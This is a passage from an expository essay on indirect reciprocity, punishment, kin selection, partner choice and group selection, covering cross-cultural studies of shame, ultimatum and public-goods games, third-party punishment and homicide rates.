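Suppose that each observer misreads 1% of acts, so *e* is about 2%. If everyone agrees at first, two observers will agree about 83% of people after ten rounds of judging and about 57% after 50. If each observer misreads 5% of acts, agreement falls to 56% after only ten rounds. In both cases agreement approaches 50%, the level expected from tossing coins. Observers can then learn almost nothing from a person's reputation about how that person has behaved, and people lose their reason to protect their reputations.

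Earlier theorists had identified eight rules for judging and helping that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues tested these rules in more realistic models, where observers form private opinions and occasionally make mistakes. Most of the rules were no longer stable, and even when one did spread, frequent mistakes could greatly reduce cooperation.

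Researchers have since found ways to limit the damage. In *Evolution of Empathetic Moral Evaluation* (2019), Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin showed that cooperation increases if observers judge a person by what that person believed about the recipient. Bilal would then forgive Ann for refusing to help a man she took for a thief. In *Quantitative Assessment Can Stabilize Indirect Reciprocity Under Imperfect Information* (2023), Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score, so that a single misunderstanding no longer ruins someone's reputation. Both remedies let a community live with some disagreement, but they work best when the disagreement comes from mistakes.

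People with different objectives may disagree on principle, and more contact does not necessarily help. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) models two groups that prefer incompatible behaviours, so each group regards as uncooperative what the other regards as cooperative. In the model, people copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff within their own group. When the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, everyone in both groups ends up behaving uncooperatively.

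The two groups get along better with other payoffs. Helbing and Johansson give the example of a beach where some people prefer to wear swimsuits and others prefer to be naked. If people benefit more from doing what they prefer than from behaving like the person they meet, everybody does as they like and the two customs coexist. If they benefit more from matching the other person, one group usually gives up its own custom, and which group does so depends partly on their relative power. People can therefore live with a disagreement about clothing fairly easily when they don't much mind being different, but it is harder to imagine two customs about theft coexisting.

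Even people who both want to cooperate may disagree about how. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple game. Suppose Ann and Bilal share a well and must choose between two schedules. The first gives Ann 4 points and Bilal 1, and the second gives each of them 2. If they try to follow different schedules, both get nothing. Ann can argue for the first because it produces the larger total, and Bilal for the second because it is equal. Neither argument is just an excuse for selfishness, and if both accepted either schedule, neither would gain by departing from it. But if each regards the other's schedule as a violation and responds by insisting on their own, both will go without water.

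The condition for repeated play shows that Ann and Bilal can keep cooperating if they are patient, but not which form of cooperation to choose. Punishment doesn't settle that choice either, because it can uphold almost any costly rule, as Henrich and Muthukrishna stress. Ann would punish Bilal for drawing water on what she considers the wrong day, and he would see her punishment as an unprovoked attack.

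These mechanisms therefore depend on some agreement, as well as helping to produce it. People don't have to agree about religion or the best kind of life, but they do have to agree roughly on which acts deserve punishment. Where they can't, they can accept a common judge. If everyone on the street treats a court's verdict on Dov as final, they will all respond to him in the same way, even if the verdict is wrong. Ann can still privately believe that he stole the ladder, as long as she acts on the court's verdict.

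## Why do societies arrive at similar prohibitions?

Societies probably share the basic prohibitions for several reasons. People everywhere are easy to injure and have things that others want. Most children seem to disapprove of hitting and stealing from a very early age. Groups that could not control violence and theft have probably tended to lose members or break up. Societies have also inherited rules and copied them from one another.

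These causes lead to different predictions about people with unfamiliar objectives. A rule that rests on evolved human feelings may mean nothing to someone who lacks them, while one that solves a problem for anyone who wants to stay alive should suit a much wider range of people. If most societies inherited their rules from a few common ancestors, their agreement is weak evidence for either explanation.

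### Relatives and partners

Natural selection can favour kindness to relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same genes. Biologists call this kin selection. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the standard condition, which is that selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose Ann could steal a tool that is worth 3 to her and 8 to its owner. If the owner is her brother, the theft costs her 0.5 × 8 = 4 in genetic terms, so selection favours leaving the tool alone. If the owner is a cousin it costs her only 1, and if the owner is an unrelated neighbour it costs her nothing.

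Kin selection predicts that restraint is strong within families and fades quickly outside them. It may help explain why people condemn harming a parent or a child so strongly. But the basic prohibitions also protect neighbours who are not relatives, which requires another explanation.

One possible explanation is partner choice. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) argues that human morality is an adaptation to competition to be chosen for joint projects. Suppose Bilal needs a partner for a fishing trip that will bring in 10 fish. Ann offers him 3 of them and Chen offers him 5, so he chooses Chen and Ann gets nothing. If Chen had offered 7, leaving himself only 3, Bilal would have been exploiting him. When everyone has equally good alternatives, the best policy is to share costs and benefits equally, and people who rob or cheat their partners soon lose them.

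Baumard and his co-authors find support for their theory in economic games, where people consider each person's effort and talent when dividing money. In a published comment, *From partner choice to equity*, the psychologist Felix Warneken accepts the general approach but thinks it doesn't explain why people also set merit aside to help those in need. The theory also requires people to be able to change partners. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people in most past societies lived in tight kin groups and were much less free to do this than modern city-dwellers, and that partner choice matters less in some foraging societies too.

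If partner choice shaped the rules, they should protect people whom others want as partners and who are free to leave. The evidence on whom societies leave unprotected fits this prediction. A slave cannot go and work for a kinder master, and in many places a wife could not easily leave a violent husband.

Partner choice can support both claims about robustness. It gives anyone who needs partners, for whatever purpose, a present incentive to cooperate, which supports the tolerance claim. It is also an account of how people came to care about fairness, which supports the reliability claim, but only for a species with that evolutionary history.

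### Do children have to learn that hitting is wrong?

Jones and colleagues argue that humans have an evolved mechanism specifically for acquiring intuitions of justice, much as they have one for acquiring language. They call an idea innate if it develops reliably in every member of the species across the whole range of plausible environments. They don't think babies are born with opinions about crime. The rival view is that children learn about justice the way they learn most other things.

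Their best evidence comes from young children. The psychologist Judith Smetana showed children aged about two and a half to five pictures of moral offences, such as hitting another child or taking someone's apple, and of breaches of convention, such as not saying grace before a snack. The children rated how bad each act was by pointing to frowns of different sizes. Most gave the moral offences the worst rating, and they thought hitting and taking would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. In another study, six-year-olds judged physical violence to be worse than theft. Researchers have found that preschool children in Hong Kong also distinguish morality from convention.

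Henrich and Muthukrishna describe an experiment in Boston that suggests some reactions need less teaching than others. Children aged four to nine played a computer game in which another player either gave them a sticker or took one from them. The four-year-olds were fully inclined to take revenge on a thief. The inclination to repay a gift grew gradually with age, and stories about characters who returned favours strengthened it. Chimpanzees also take revenge, but researchers have found little sign that they reliably repay help.

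An idea that appears early in childhood may still be learned rather than innate. By the age of three, most children have felt the pain of a blow and heard an adult tell them off for hitting someone. Children in every society have these experiences, so they could all learn from them that hitting is wrong.

In a study that complicates the case for similar prohibitions, Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindu Brahman children in India to rank 39 acts by seriousness. The children ranked first an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death. A husband who beat his wife because she kept going to the cinema alone came 35th. Jones and colleagues reply that the children believed the son was endangering his father's soul and the wife was breaking a serious obligation. On this account, children in Boston and in India share the principle that harm is wrong but differ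 in their beliefs about the world. But if local beliefs can make a haircut more serious than a beating, culture determines most of the content of the rules even when the principle is shared.

Jones and colleagues also object to the idea that individuals simply adopt whichever norms are best for their group. People usually put their own interests first, as the decline of contributions in public goods games shows. Working out which norms are efficient is also extremely hard. They say the Maya and the Easter Islanders, for example, failed to foresee how their customs would ruin their resources.

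These are good objections to that idea, but a rule against theft requires neither public spirit nor foresight. Ann wants Bilal to stay out of her shed and he wants her to stay out of his, so each has a selfish reason to support the rule. People can also see that theft is a problem much more easily than they can predict soil erosion. Jones and colleagues also argue that people's lives differ so much that learning would have produced far more variation in their intuitions. That would follow only if people with different lives learned different lessons about violence and theft.

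Research on shame provides a test in more varied societies. In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) studied 899 people in 15 small communities, including Mongolian herders, Ecuadorian forager-gardeners and Japanese fishers. They wrote 12 descriptions of acts and traits that might make others think less of a person, such as stealing from the community, laziness and ugliness. Some participants rated how negatively they would view someone who fitted each description, while others rated how ashamed they would be if it fitted them.

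The two sets of ratings matched closely within each community, with an average correlation of 0.84. Shame in one community also matched the disapproval of people in the other 14 (0.69 on average), most of whom its members would never meet. Communities that were closer together, or had more similar languages or religions, did not agree more than others. Sznycer and colleagues concluded that shame is part of human biology and that contact between cultures is unlikely to explain the agreement.

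The researchers wrote the descriptions to bring out shared values, so these were not a random sample of possible disgraces, and they accept that agreement would be lower for matters peculiar to one culture. Easy comparisons, between situations that clearly differ in how shameful they are, probably raised the correlations too. A later study, *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, used 75 situations ranging from appropriate to disgraceful. American and Indian shame ratings correlated at 0.72 across all 75 situations and at 0.43 across the 25 disgraceful ones.

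People may also have evolved a readiness to feel ashamed of whatever their neighbours look down on. Disapproval by local people accounted for 71% of the variation in shame on average, and disapproval by people elsewhere for 48%. A person with this readiness would learn to be ashamed of theft in one place and of eating a forbidden animal in another. That alone would not explain why different places have similar rules.

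### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

A famous result in the theory of cooperation makes that similarity more puzzling. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models groups whose members can punish one another. In one of its models, as described in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015), punishers make free riders cooperate. If punishers gain more from this cooperation than they lose by punishing, the population settles into a stable mixture of punishers, free riders, and people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

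In the other model, punishers also punish people who fail to punish. This deals with the second-order free-rider problem, but it works for any rule. Suppose a village of 20 people requires everybody to burn a basket of grain, worth 1 point, at each new moon. If Ann keeps her basket, each of the other 19 villagers spends 0.1 points to take 0.5 from her, and they treat anyone who refuses to join in as another offender.

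Ann would gain 1 point by keeping her grain and lose 9.5. If Bilal burned his grain but refused to punish her, he would save 0.1 points and lose about 9. So nobody gains overall by breaking either part of the rule. If the villagers gave their grain to a hungry family instead of burning it, these numbers would stay the same, because they don't include the benefit to the family.

A village without the rule is also stable. A lone villager who followed it would lose 1 point by burning a basket and 1.9 by punishing 19 neighbours. Each neighbour would lose only 0.5 points from the punishment, less than a basket is worth, so they would all keep their grain. Theorists use the term "equilibrium selection problem" for the question of which stable outcome a group ends up in.

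Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a real village in Fiji where a similar system upholds rules about helping with community projects, contributing food to feasts and even which way a house should face. People who repeatedly break these rules lose their good standing, and others can then exploit them without consequences. When one family kept working on Sundays, somebody stole their cooking pots and crops while they were away and set fire to one of their fields. Villagers would normally have joined in finding the culprit, but this time they did nothing. The threat of theft helped to enforce the Sabbath at no loss to the village, because the thief gained by keeping the stolen goods.

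Boyd and Richerson's result partly supports the tolerance claim, because the villagers' threat works on anyone who would rather lose 1 point than 9.5, whatever they think of burning grain. But punishment alone does not explain why so many societies forbid theft while so few require people to burn their food.

Real people may be less willing to enforce pointless rules than the villagers in the example. The main finding of a recent study is its title, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people punish to maintain their group's norms or to get better treatment for themselves. Wherever the two theories predicted different behaviour, participants behaved as the second predicted. If people mostly punish those who exploit them, it is less surprising that rules against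 exploitation are common. However, such experiments involve small sums and unfamiliar partners, whereas people who enforce a food taboo in their own village usually believe that it matters.

### Competition between groups

Henrich and Muthukrishna discuss three processes that could favour some stable rules over others. Powerful people may push for rules that benefit them, as when the wealthy obtain low taxes or the right to several wives. Some rules may survive epidemics and floods better than others. And groups with useful rules may outcompete groups without them, a process called cultural group selection.

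This competition can happen without war. Suppose one village protects property and another does not. Families may move from the second to the first, and their children will grow up with its rules. The safer village may also raise more children, or get through a drought that scatters its neighbour. Other villages may copy it because it is rich. After enough generations, most people in the region would live under a rule against theft, even if nobody had tried to work out which rules were best.

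The theory predicts rules that benefit the group and protect its members more than outsiders. The Turkana of Kenya fit this prediction well. They think it is wrong to raid other Turkana, including distant strangers, but not to raid the surrounding tribes. However, kin selection and partner choice also predict better treatment for insiders, so this pattern does little to show which theory is right.

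Group selection needs groups to differ. Let *F* be the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. In the models that Henrich and Muthukrishna review, competition between groups can sustain a costly kind of cooperation when

*b*/*c* > (1 − *F*)/*F*,

where *b* is the benefit the cooperation produces and *c* is its cost. The table applies this to measurements of 759 people from four Kenyan tribes and to a typical figure for genetic differences between African tribal populations.

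| Variation between groups | *F* | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, most different tribes | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Norms, least different tribes | 0.087 | 10.5 |
| Norms, most different clans within a tribe | 0.058 | 16.2 |
| Genes | 0.002 | 499 |

Biologists have good reason to doubt that competition between groups shaped genes for cooperation, because migration and intermarriage keep groups genetically similar. Norms can stay distinct despite migration, because migrants' children usually adopt the customs of the place where they grow up. In the Kenyan study, people were also more willing to cooperate with members of groups whose norms resembled their own. The theory predicts this, but trade and friendship between two groups could also explain it, by making their norms more similar and their members more willing to cooperate.

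Critics also object that free riders do well inside a cooperative group and so destroy it from within. Henrich and Muthukrishna reply that punishment and reputation deal with free riders, and that competition between groups only determines which of the many stable rules spread. This answers the objection if punishment and reputation do work within groups.

Other critics think group selection is unnecessary. Krasnow and colleagues (2015) simulated agents that inherited one probability of cooperating and another of punishing free riders. Once punished, a free rider cooperated whenever that punisher was present. The punisher therefore benefited personally, especially since agents moved between overlapping groups and kept meeting new free riders. Over 10,000 generations, both punishment and cooperation evolved easily without selection between groups. But the largest groups had 25 members, and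 agents could not punish cooperators. The simulation therefore shows how cooperation could spread, but not why harmful rules would not spread as well.

Evidence from experiments and other models is mixed. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that people punished defectors in their own group more when it was competing with another group, but did not punish cooperators more. This fits cultural group selection, though it only shows how people react to competition now. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) found that neither competition between groups nor repeated dealings reliably led to cooperation in their models. That result is about whether cooperation evolves in the first place, so it does not affect the earlier calculation that two patient neighbours who already cooperate have reason to continue.

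Norms may also have changed the people who live under them. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that modern hunter-gatherers often ostracize or beat persistent offenders, and sometimes kill them. If earlier societies did the same for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, people who could not control their aggression would have left fewer descendants, and later generations would have become more docile. This would help explain why most people now accept the basic prohibitions. It would also weaken the tolerance claim, since the mechanisms would work well on living humans partly because they removed many of the people they did not work on.

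### The same problems everywhere

Societies may have similar rules because they face similar problems, as Hart thought. His argument starts from the wish to survive and relies on five simple facts about human beings and their surroundings. He called the rules that these facts support "the minimum content of natural law". The table also shows how the facts might have been different.

| Fact | What it gives people reason to have | How it could have been different |
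|---|---|---|
| People are easy to injure | Limits on violence | Creatures with unbreakable shells would hardly need them |
| People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence | Mutual restraint | One person might be able to dominate everyone else |
| People care about others only to a limited extent | Rules against harming others | Angels would not need them and devils would not keep them |
| Food, shelter and other necessities are scarce | Some form of property | Creatures that took their food from the air might not need it |
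| People vary in foresight and self-control | Organised penalties | People who always followed their long-term interests might need none |

Hart thought penalties were necessary mainly to assure those who would obey willingly that others could not take advantage of them.

If Hart was right, societies should arrive at the same basic rules independently but differ on details that the five facts leave open. This fits the evidence fairly well. People need some form of property, but the five facts don't determine whether land should belong to a person or a clan. They also don't determine whether to allow divorce or marijuana, and both individuals and societies disagree on such matters. Curry and colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation extends the same idea to seven kinds of problem.

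A good reason for a rule does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and Hart distinguished reasons from causes. For most of history, people lacked clean water and vaccines despite having good reasons to want them. A rule against theft is easier to invent than a vaccine, since anyone who loses a tool to a thief will think of it. But the rule still has to spread and last, and Hart's account doesn't explain how without adding social learning, punishment or competition between groups.

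Hart's explanation supports the tolerance claim more than the others do, because a monk and a millionaire both need other people not to kill them. But if the rules come from a wish to survive that nearly all humans share, the variety in their other objectives is a weak test of that claim. Someone who does not mind dying, or whom nobody can hurt, has less reason to accept the rules.

### Inherited and borrowed rules

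In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent of one another. This question, now called Galton's problem, affects every count of societies that forbid theft.

Suppose that a share *p* of all societies reject respect for property. If a researcher studies *n* independent societies, the probability of finding no exceptions is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

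(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies. With *n* = 54, 0.05^(1/54) is about 0.946, so *p* could be as high as 5.4%. If those societies belong to only ten independent lineages, and each society has kept its ancestors' rule, then *n* is 10, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, and *p* could be as high as 25.9%.

| Independent cases without an exception | Highest plausible share of exceptions |
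|---|---|
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 45.1% |

Nobody knows the right value of *n*. The researchers chose their sample to reduce the problem, but no sample can eliminate it, because all humans have common ancestors. Trade, conquest and missionaries have also spread rules between societies with very different origins.

The shame study offers some evidence against borrowing, since neighbouring communities agreed no more than distant ones. But this comparison can detect only influences that reached some communities and not others. If governments, schools and world religions had taught all 15 communities that stealing is shameful, the communities would agree regardless of distance, language or religion.

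Common ancestry is also an incomplete explanation, because customs change. Suppose a rule against theft had a 1% chance of disappearing in each generation and never came back. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, the chance that a given lineage still had it would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Societies with common ancestors now differ enormously in their gods, their marriage customs and what they will eat. If they all still have a rule against theft, something must have made that rule unusually hard to lose or easy to reinvent. Ten lineages that each kept it for thousands of years are therefore better evidence than ten brief observations, although the sample size is still ten.

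Societies that willingly borrow a rule have to find it acceptable, so a rule that people with many different customs adopt this way probably suits a fairly wide range of goals. But people may also copy a rule because its source is rich or powerful, or because a conqueror forces them to.

### Societies that left no record

Some societies may have lacked the basic prohibitions and collapsed before anyone could describe them. Ethnographers usually study communities that have already lasted for generations. They are unlikely to arrive during the short life of a settlement whose members rob and kill one another, and its survivors would probably scatter and join other groups.

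An invented example shows how much this could distort the evidence. Suppose half of all new societies establish a rule against theft. Societies with the rule have a 2% chance of collapsing in each generation, and those without it have a 20% chance. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, 67% of the societies with the rule remain (0.98²⁰), but only 1.2% of those without it (0.8²⁰). Societies without the rule then make up 1.7% of the survivors, and a random sample of 54 survivors would have about a 40% chance of including none of them.

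In this example the rule is very useful to a society, which supports Hart's view that people have good reason to adopt it. But the mechanisms meant to establish it fail half the time, so neither the tolerance claim nor the reliability claim would be justified. An anthropologist who saw only the surviving societies could not tell this history from one in which almost every society succeeded at the first attempt. Records of new settlements from their first day, including those that soon failed, would be much better evidence.

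## Do shared rules produce the same behaviour everywhere?

Societies that forbid much the same acts still differ widely in how their members behave. People offer a stranger half of a windfall in some places and a quarter in others. Letting people punish free riders nearly doubles contributions in some cities and has no effect in others. Jamaica's homicide rate in 2022 was more than 200 times Japan's.

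### Sharing money in 15 small societies

University students play economic games in much the same way in most countries. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) tested whether other people do too by running the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and small farmers (*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*).

The main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player, Ann, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, Bilal. If he accepts, they keep their shares, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish Bilal would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish Ann who knew this would offer him almost nothing. The players were anonymous to each other and played only once, and the sum they divided was worth at least a day's local wages.

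Students usually offer 40% to 45% on average, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. The table shows nine of the small-scale societies. The last two columns give the researchers' own rankings of how much people gain by cooperating in everyday life and how much they depend on markets. Higher numbers mean greater gains or more dependence.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Gains from cooperation | Use of markets |
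|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not tested with real offers | 7 | 9 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 44% | 9 of 118 | 1 | 10 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 43% | 2 of 15 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 4.5 |
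| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 | 2 |

Henrich and colleagues concluded that these two features of a society explain a substantial part of the differences between groups. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain how people played. Across all 15 societies, the average offer correlates at about 0.64 with the ranking for gains from cooperation and 0.47 with the ranking for markets. Without Lamalera, a whaling village where people depend heavily on working in teams, the correlations fall to about 0.43 and 0.38, which is weak evidence from 14 societies.

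Fear of refusal does not explain the offers well either. The Tsimane refused no offers, even though nearly half were 30% or less. Yet they offered more on average than the Hadza, who refused almost a quarter of all offers. In every group where anyone refused, the average offer was higher than the one the researchers estimated would have earned the most money, though people who dislike risk might offer a little extra to be safe.

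The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. Neither a selfish person nor someone who objects only to being cheated would refuse an offer of more than half.

Ann breaks no basic prohibition when she keeps most of a windfall. The game tests a standard of fair sharing, and Curry and colleagues found less evidence for fair division than for any other value they studied in their records of 60 societies. People who equally respect others' property can therefore make very different offers. A common project in which some people free-ride is a closer test of the basic prohibitions, because a free rider takes a benefit that other people have contributed to.

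### The same punishment in 16 cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one such experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and mostly did not know each other. They played the public goods game described earlier, with the same 20 tokens each and the same returns. Groups kept the same members for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, a player could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member, up to ten times per target, and nobody learned who had punished them.

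| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
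| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

In five cities, the change in contributions was too small to rule out chance. Groups whose contributions did not rise were worse off with the option to punish, because they lost tokens to punishment.

Without punishment, students in Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat gave more than those in Boston, so the students in these cities were not simply more selfish. Cities differed in whom students punished. Students everywhere spent roughly similar amounts on punishing people who had given less than they had, but in some cities they also spent heavily on punishing people who had given as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

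A short calculation shows why this matters so much. As before, a player gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. Let *f* be the number of punishment points a free rider can expect and *a* the number that a full contributor can expect. Contributing everything pays better than contributing nothing only if

3(*f* − *a*) > 12, or *f* − *a* > 4.

Suppose free riders receive 5 punishment points and contributors receive none. The difference of 5 is enough to make even a selfish player contribute. If contributors also receive 2 points, the difference falls to 3 and the same player free-rides, although the penalty for free riding has not changed. The results fit this closely. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

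Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Students who lost tokens could not see who had taken them, but the highest contributors were the most likely suspects, and students who had just been punished tended to punish high contributors more. The researchers also suggest that some people may enjoy being ahead, resent generous players for making them look bad, or distrust a stranger who seems too generous.

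Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging less strongly. The World Values Survey measured these attitudes on a scale from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified). Averages in the 16 countries ranged from 6.91 to 9.79, so people in all of them tended to condemn such behaviour, but with different degrees of conviction. The groups formed at their universities still behaved very differently.

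The correlation between low contributions and antisocial punishment doesn't show which causes the other. The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* suggests that high cooperation leads to more antisocial punishment. If so, the pattern across cities would arise because antisocial punishment lowers contributions. But students in the cities with the most antisocial punishment also gave less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had experienced it. They may have expected it, or something else about their societies may have affected both their giving and their punishing.

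### Who punishes offenders?

Outside the laboratory, people other than the victim punish offenders almost everywhere. For *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files for passages about offences and sanctions in 60 mostly non-industrial societies. At least two readers coded each of 3,961 passages. A society counted as having some form of punishment if at least two passages, each confirmed by two readers, described it.

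By this standard, third parties punished offenders in 94.1% of the societies, and victims did in 67.2%. Among the societies with third-party punishment, 92.9% had people or institutions that punished on behalf of the wider community. The victim's relatives punished offenders in 39.0%, and friends or allies did in 8.6%.

The broad definition of punishment included ridicule among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, where the whole camp could turn on an offender, and fines or expulsion by the courts of the Kachin in highland Myanmar. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic chose an avenger to execute a killer. In a preliminary count of 1,176 passages about punishment for the community, about 38% described institutions such as courts and 27% described people acting without them. The rest were unclear or mentioned both.

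The form of punishment varies weakly with how a society is organised. Garfield and colleagues scored each society on how specialised its work and politics were, and on how far kinship structured people's lives. They estimated how these scores affected the odds that a passage would mention each kind of punishment.

| One standard deviation more of | Kind of punishment | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
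| Specialisation | By the victim | 27% lower |
| Specialisation | For the community | 20% higher |
| Kinship | For relatives | 30% higher |

The evidence is clearest for punishment by victims, since the 90% ranges for the other two effects include no effect. The odds of people punishing on behalf of friends and allies fell by about half with each standard deviation increase in farming intensity, although the researchers had expected them to rise.

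The figure of 94.1% is evidence that third-party punishment exists in these societies, but it does not measure how often people punish or how well it works. Ethnographers notice a public beating more easily than a neighbour who stops visiting, and the search targeted passages indexed under headings such as sanctions and justice. Garfield and colleagues therefore describe their results as patterns in the ethnographic record. The record also does not show how much punishers lost by punishing, and many of them acted with their group's approval, unlike the lone punishers in laboratory experiments.

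Léo Fitouchi and Manvir Singh think punishment in small-scale societies serves mainly to restore cooperation between the offender and the victim. If Ann steals Bilal's pig, she might owe him a pig and something extra for the insult, after which they can trade again. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 comparisons between societies and cites Fitouchi and Singh's work among several case studies where third-party punishment seems rare or even absent.

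Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the same events. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, a man whose wife has committed adultery may appeal to her lineage. Her relatives may authorise him and his kinsmen to beat the other man, or help to get a payment from the offender. The payment compensates the husband, as Fitouchi and Singh would expect, but other people make the offender pay, so Garfield and colleagues would count it as third-party punishment.

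The purpose of punishment still matters for the tolerance claim. An offender has a strong reason to pay compensation if he needs to keep dealing with the victim, whatever either of them wants from the relationship. Someone who can leave, or who never wanted to trade, has much less reason to pay. A community that relies on restoring relationships would need another way to deal with that person, such as force.

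### Confrontation or gossip?

People also disagree about how to respond properly to an offender. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues showed 22,863 people ten scenes, such as someone using up a shared resource or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and then how appropriate it would be to confront the person verbally, avoid them in future, gossip about them or do nothing.

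In nearly every country, people thought worse behaviour made these sanctions more appropriate. But verbal confrontation had the highest average rating in 26 countries, while doing nothing had the highest in the other 31. In those 31, gossip was usually the most acceptable sanction, though in Thailand it was avoidance.

Physical confrontation was more acceptable in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.67 with median income), while gossip was more acceptable in richer ones (0.58). In countries where people approved more of one, they tended to approve less of the other. Participants' reports of their own responses to bad behaviour followed the same national differences, so the ratings were probably not just polite answers.

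The participants were convenience samples, and most of the behaviour was trivial. People who would ignore a man wearing headphones at a funeral might not ignore a thief. But the results suggest one way enforcement can go wrong between people who accept the same rule. If Ann thinks a shove is a fair response to queue-jumping and Bilal thinks it is an assault, Bilal may retaliate against her for enforcing a rule he also believes in.

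### Homicide

Homicide rates show how well people comply with the rule against killing. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counts a death as an intentional homicide if one person killed another illegally and meant to kill or seriously injure the victim. Our World in Data's *Homicide rate per 100,000 population of male victims* (2025) explains that the UN applies these criteria regardless of how national laws define the crime. The count includes terrorist killings but excludes killings in justified self-defence.

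According to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023), the world homicide rate in 2021 was 5.8 per 100,000 people. It was 15 in the Americas, 12.7 in Africa, and well below the world average in Asia, Europe and Oceania. Rates differ much more between countries than between regions. Lumistats' *Homicide Rate by Country*, which ranks 105 countries and territories using World Bank data, puts the Turks and Caicos Islands first in 2022, at 76.3. Fewer than 50,000 people live there, so that is only about 35 killings. Jamaica was second, at 53.1.

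Japan's homicide rate is about 0.2, so Jamaica's is more than 200 times as high. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates in the world has little meaning, because some tiny states have no homicides in some years, which makes the ratio infinite.

A yearly rate is hard to picture, so the table also gives the chance of dying by homicide over 70 years, assuming the rate stays constant and everyone faces the same risk. For a yearly risk *r*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁷⁰.

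| Place | Homicides per 100,000 people a year | Chance over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica (2022) | 53.1 | 3.6% |
| South Africa (2022) | 43.7 | 3.0% |
| Americas (2021) | 15.0 | 1.0% |
| World (2021) | 5.8 | 0.4% |
| Japan | 0.2 | 0.01% |

Even in Jamaica, about 99.95% of people were not murdered that year, and most Jamaicans have never killed anybody, so the rule against murder holds nearly all the time in both countries. But over a lifetime, one person in 27 dies by homicide in Jamaica, compared with about one in 7,000 in the other country. The existence of the rule cannot explain this difference.

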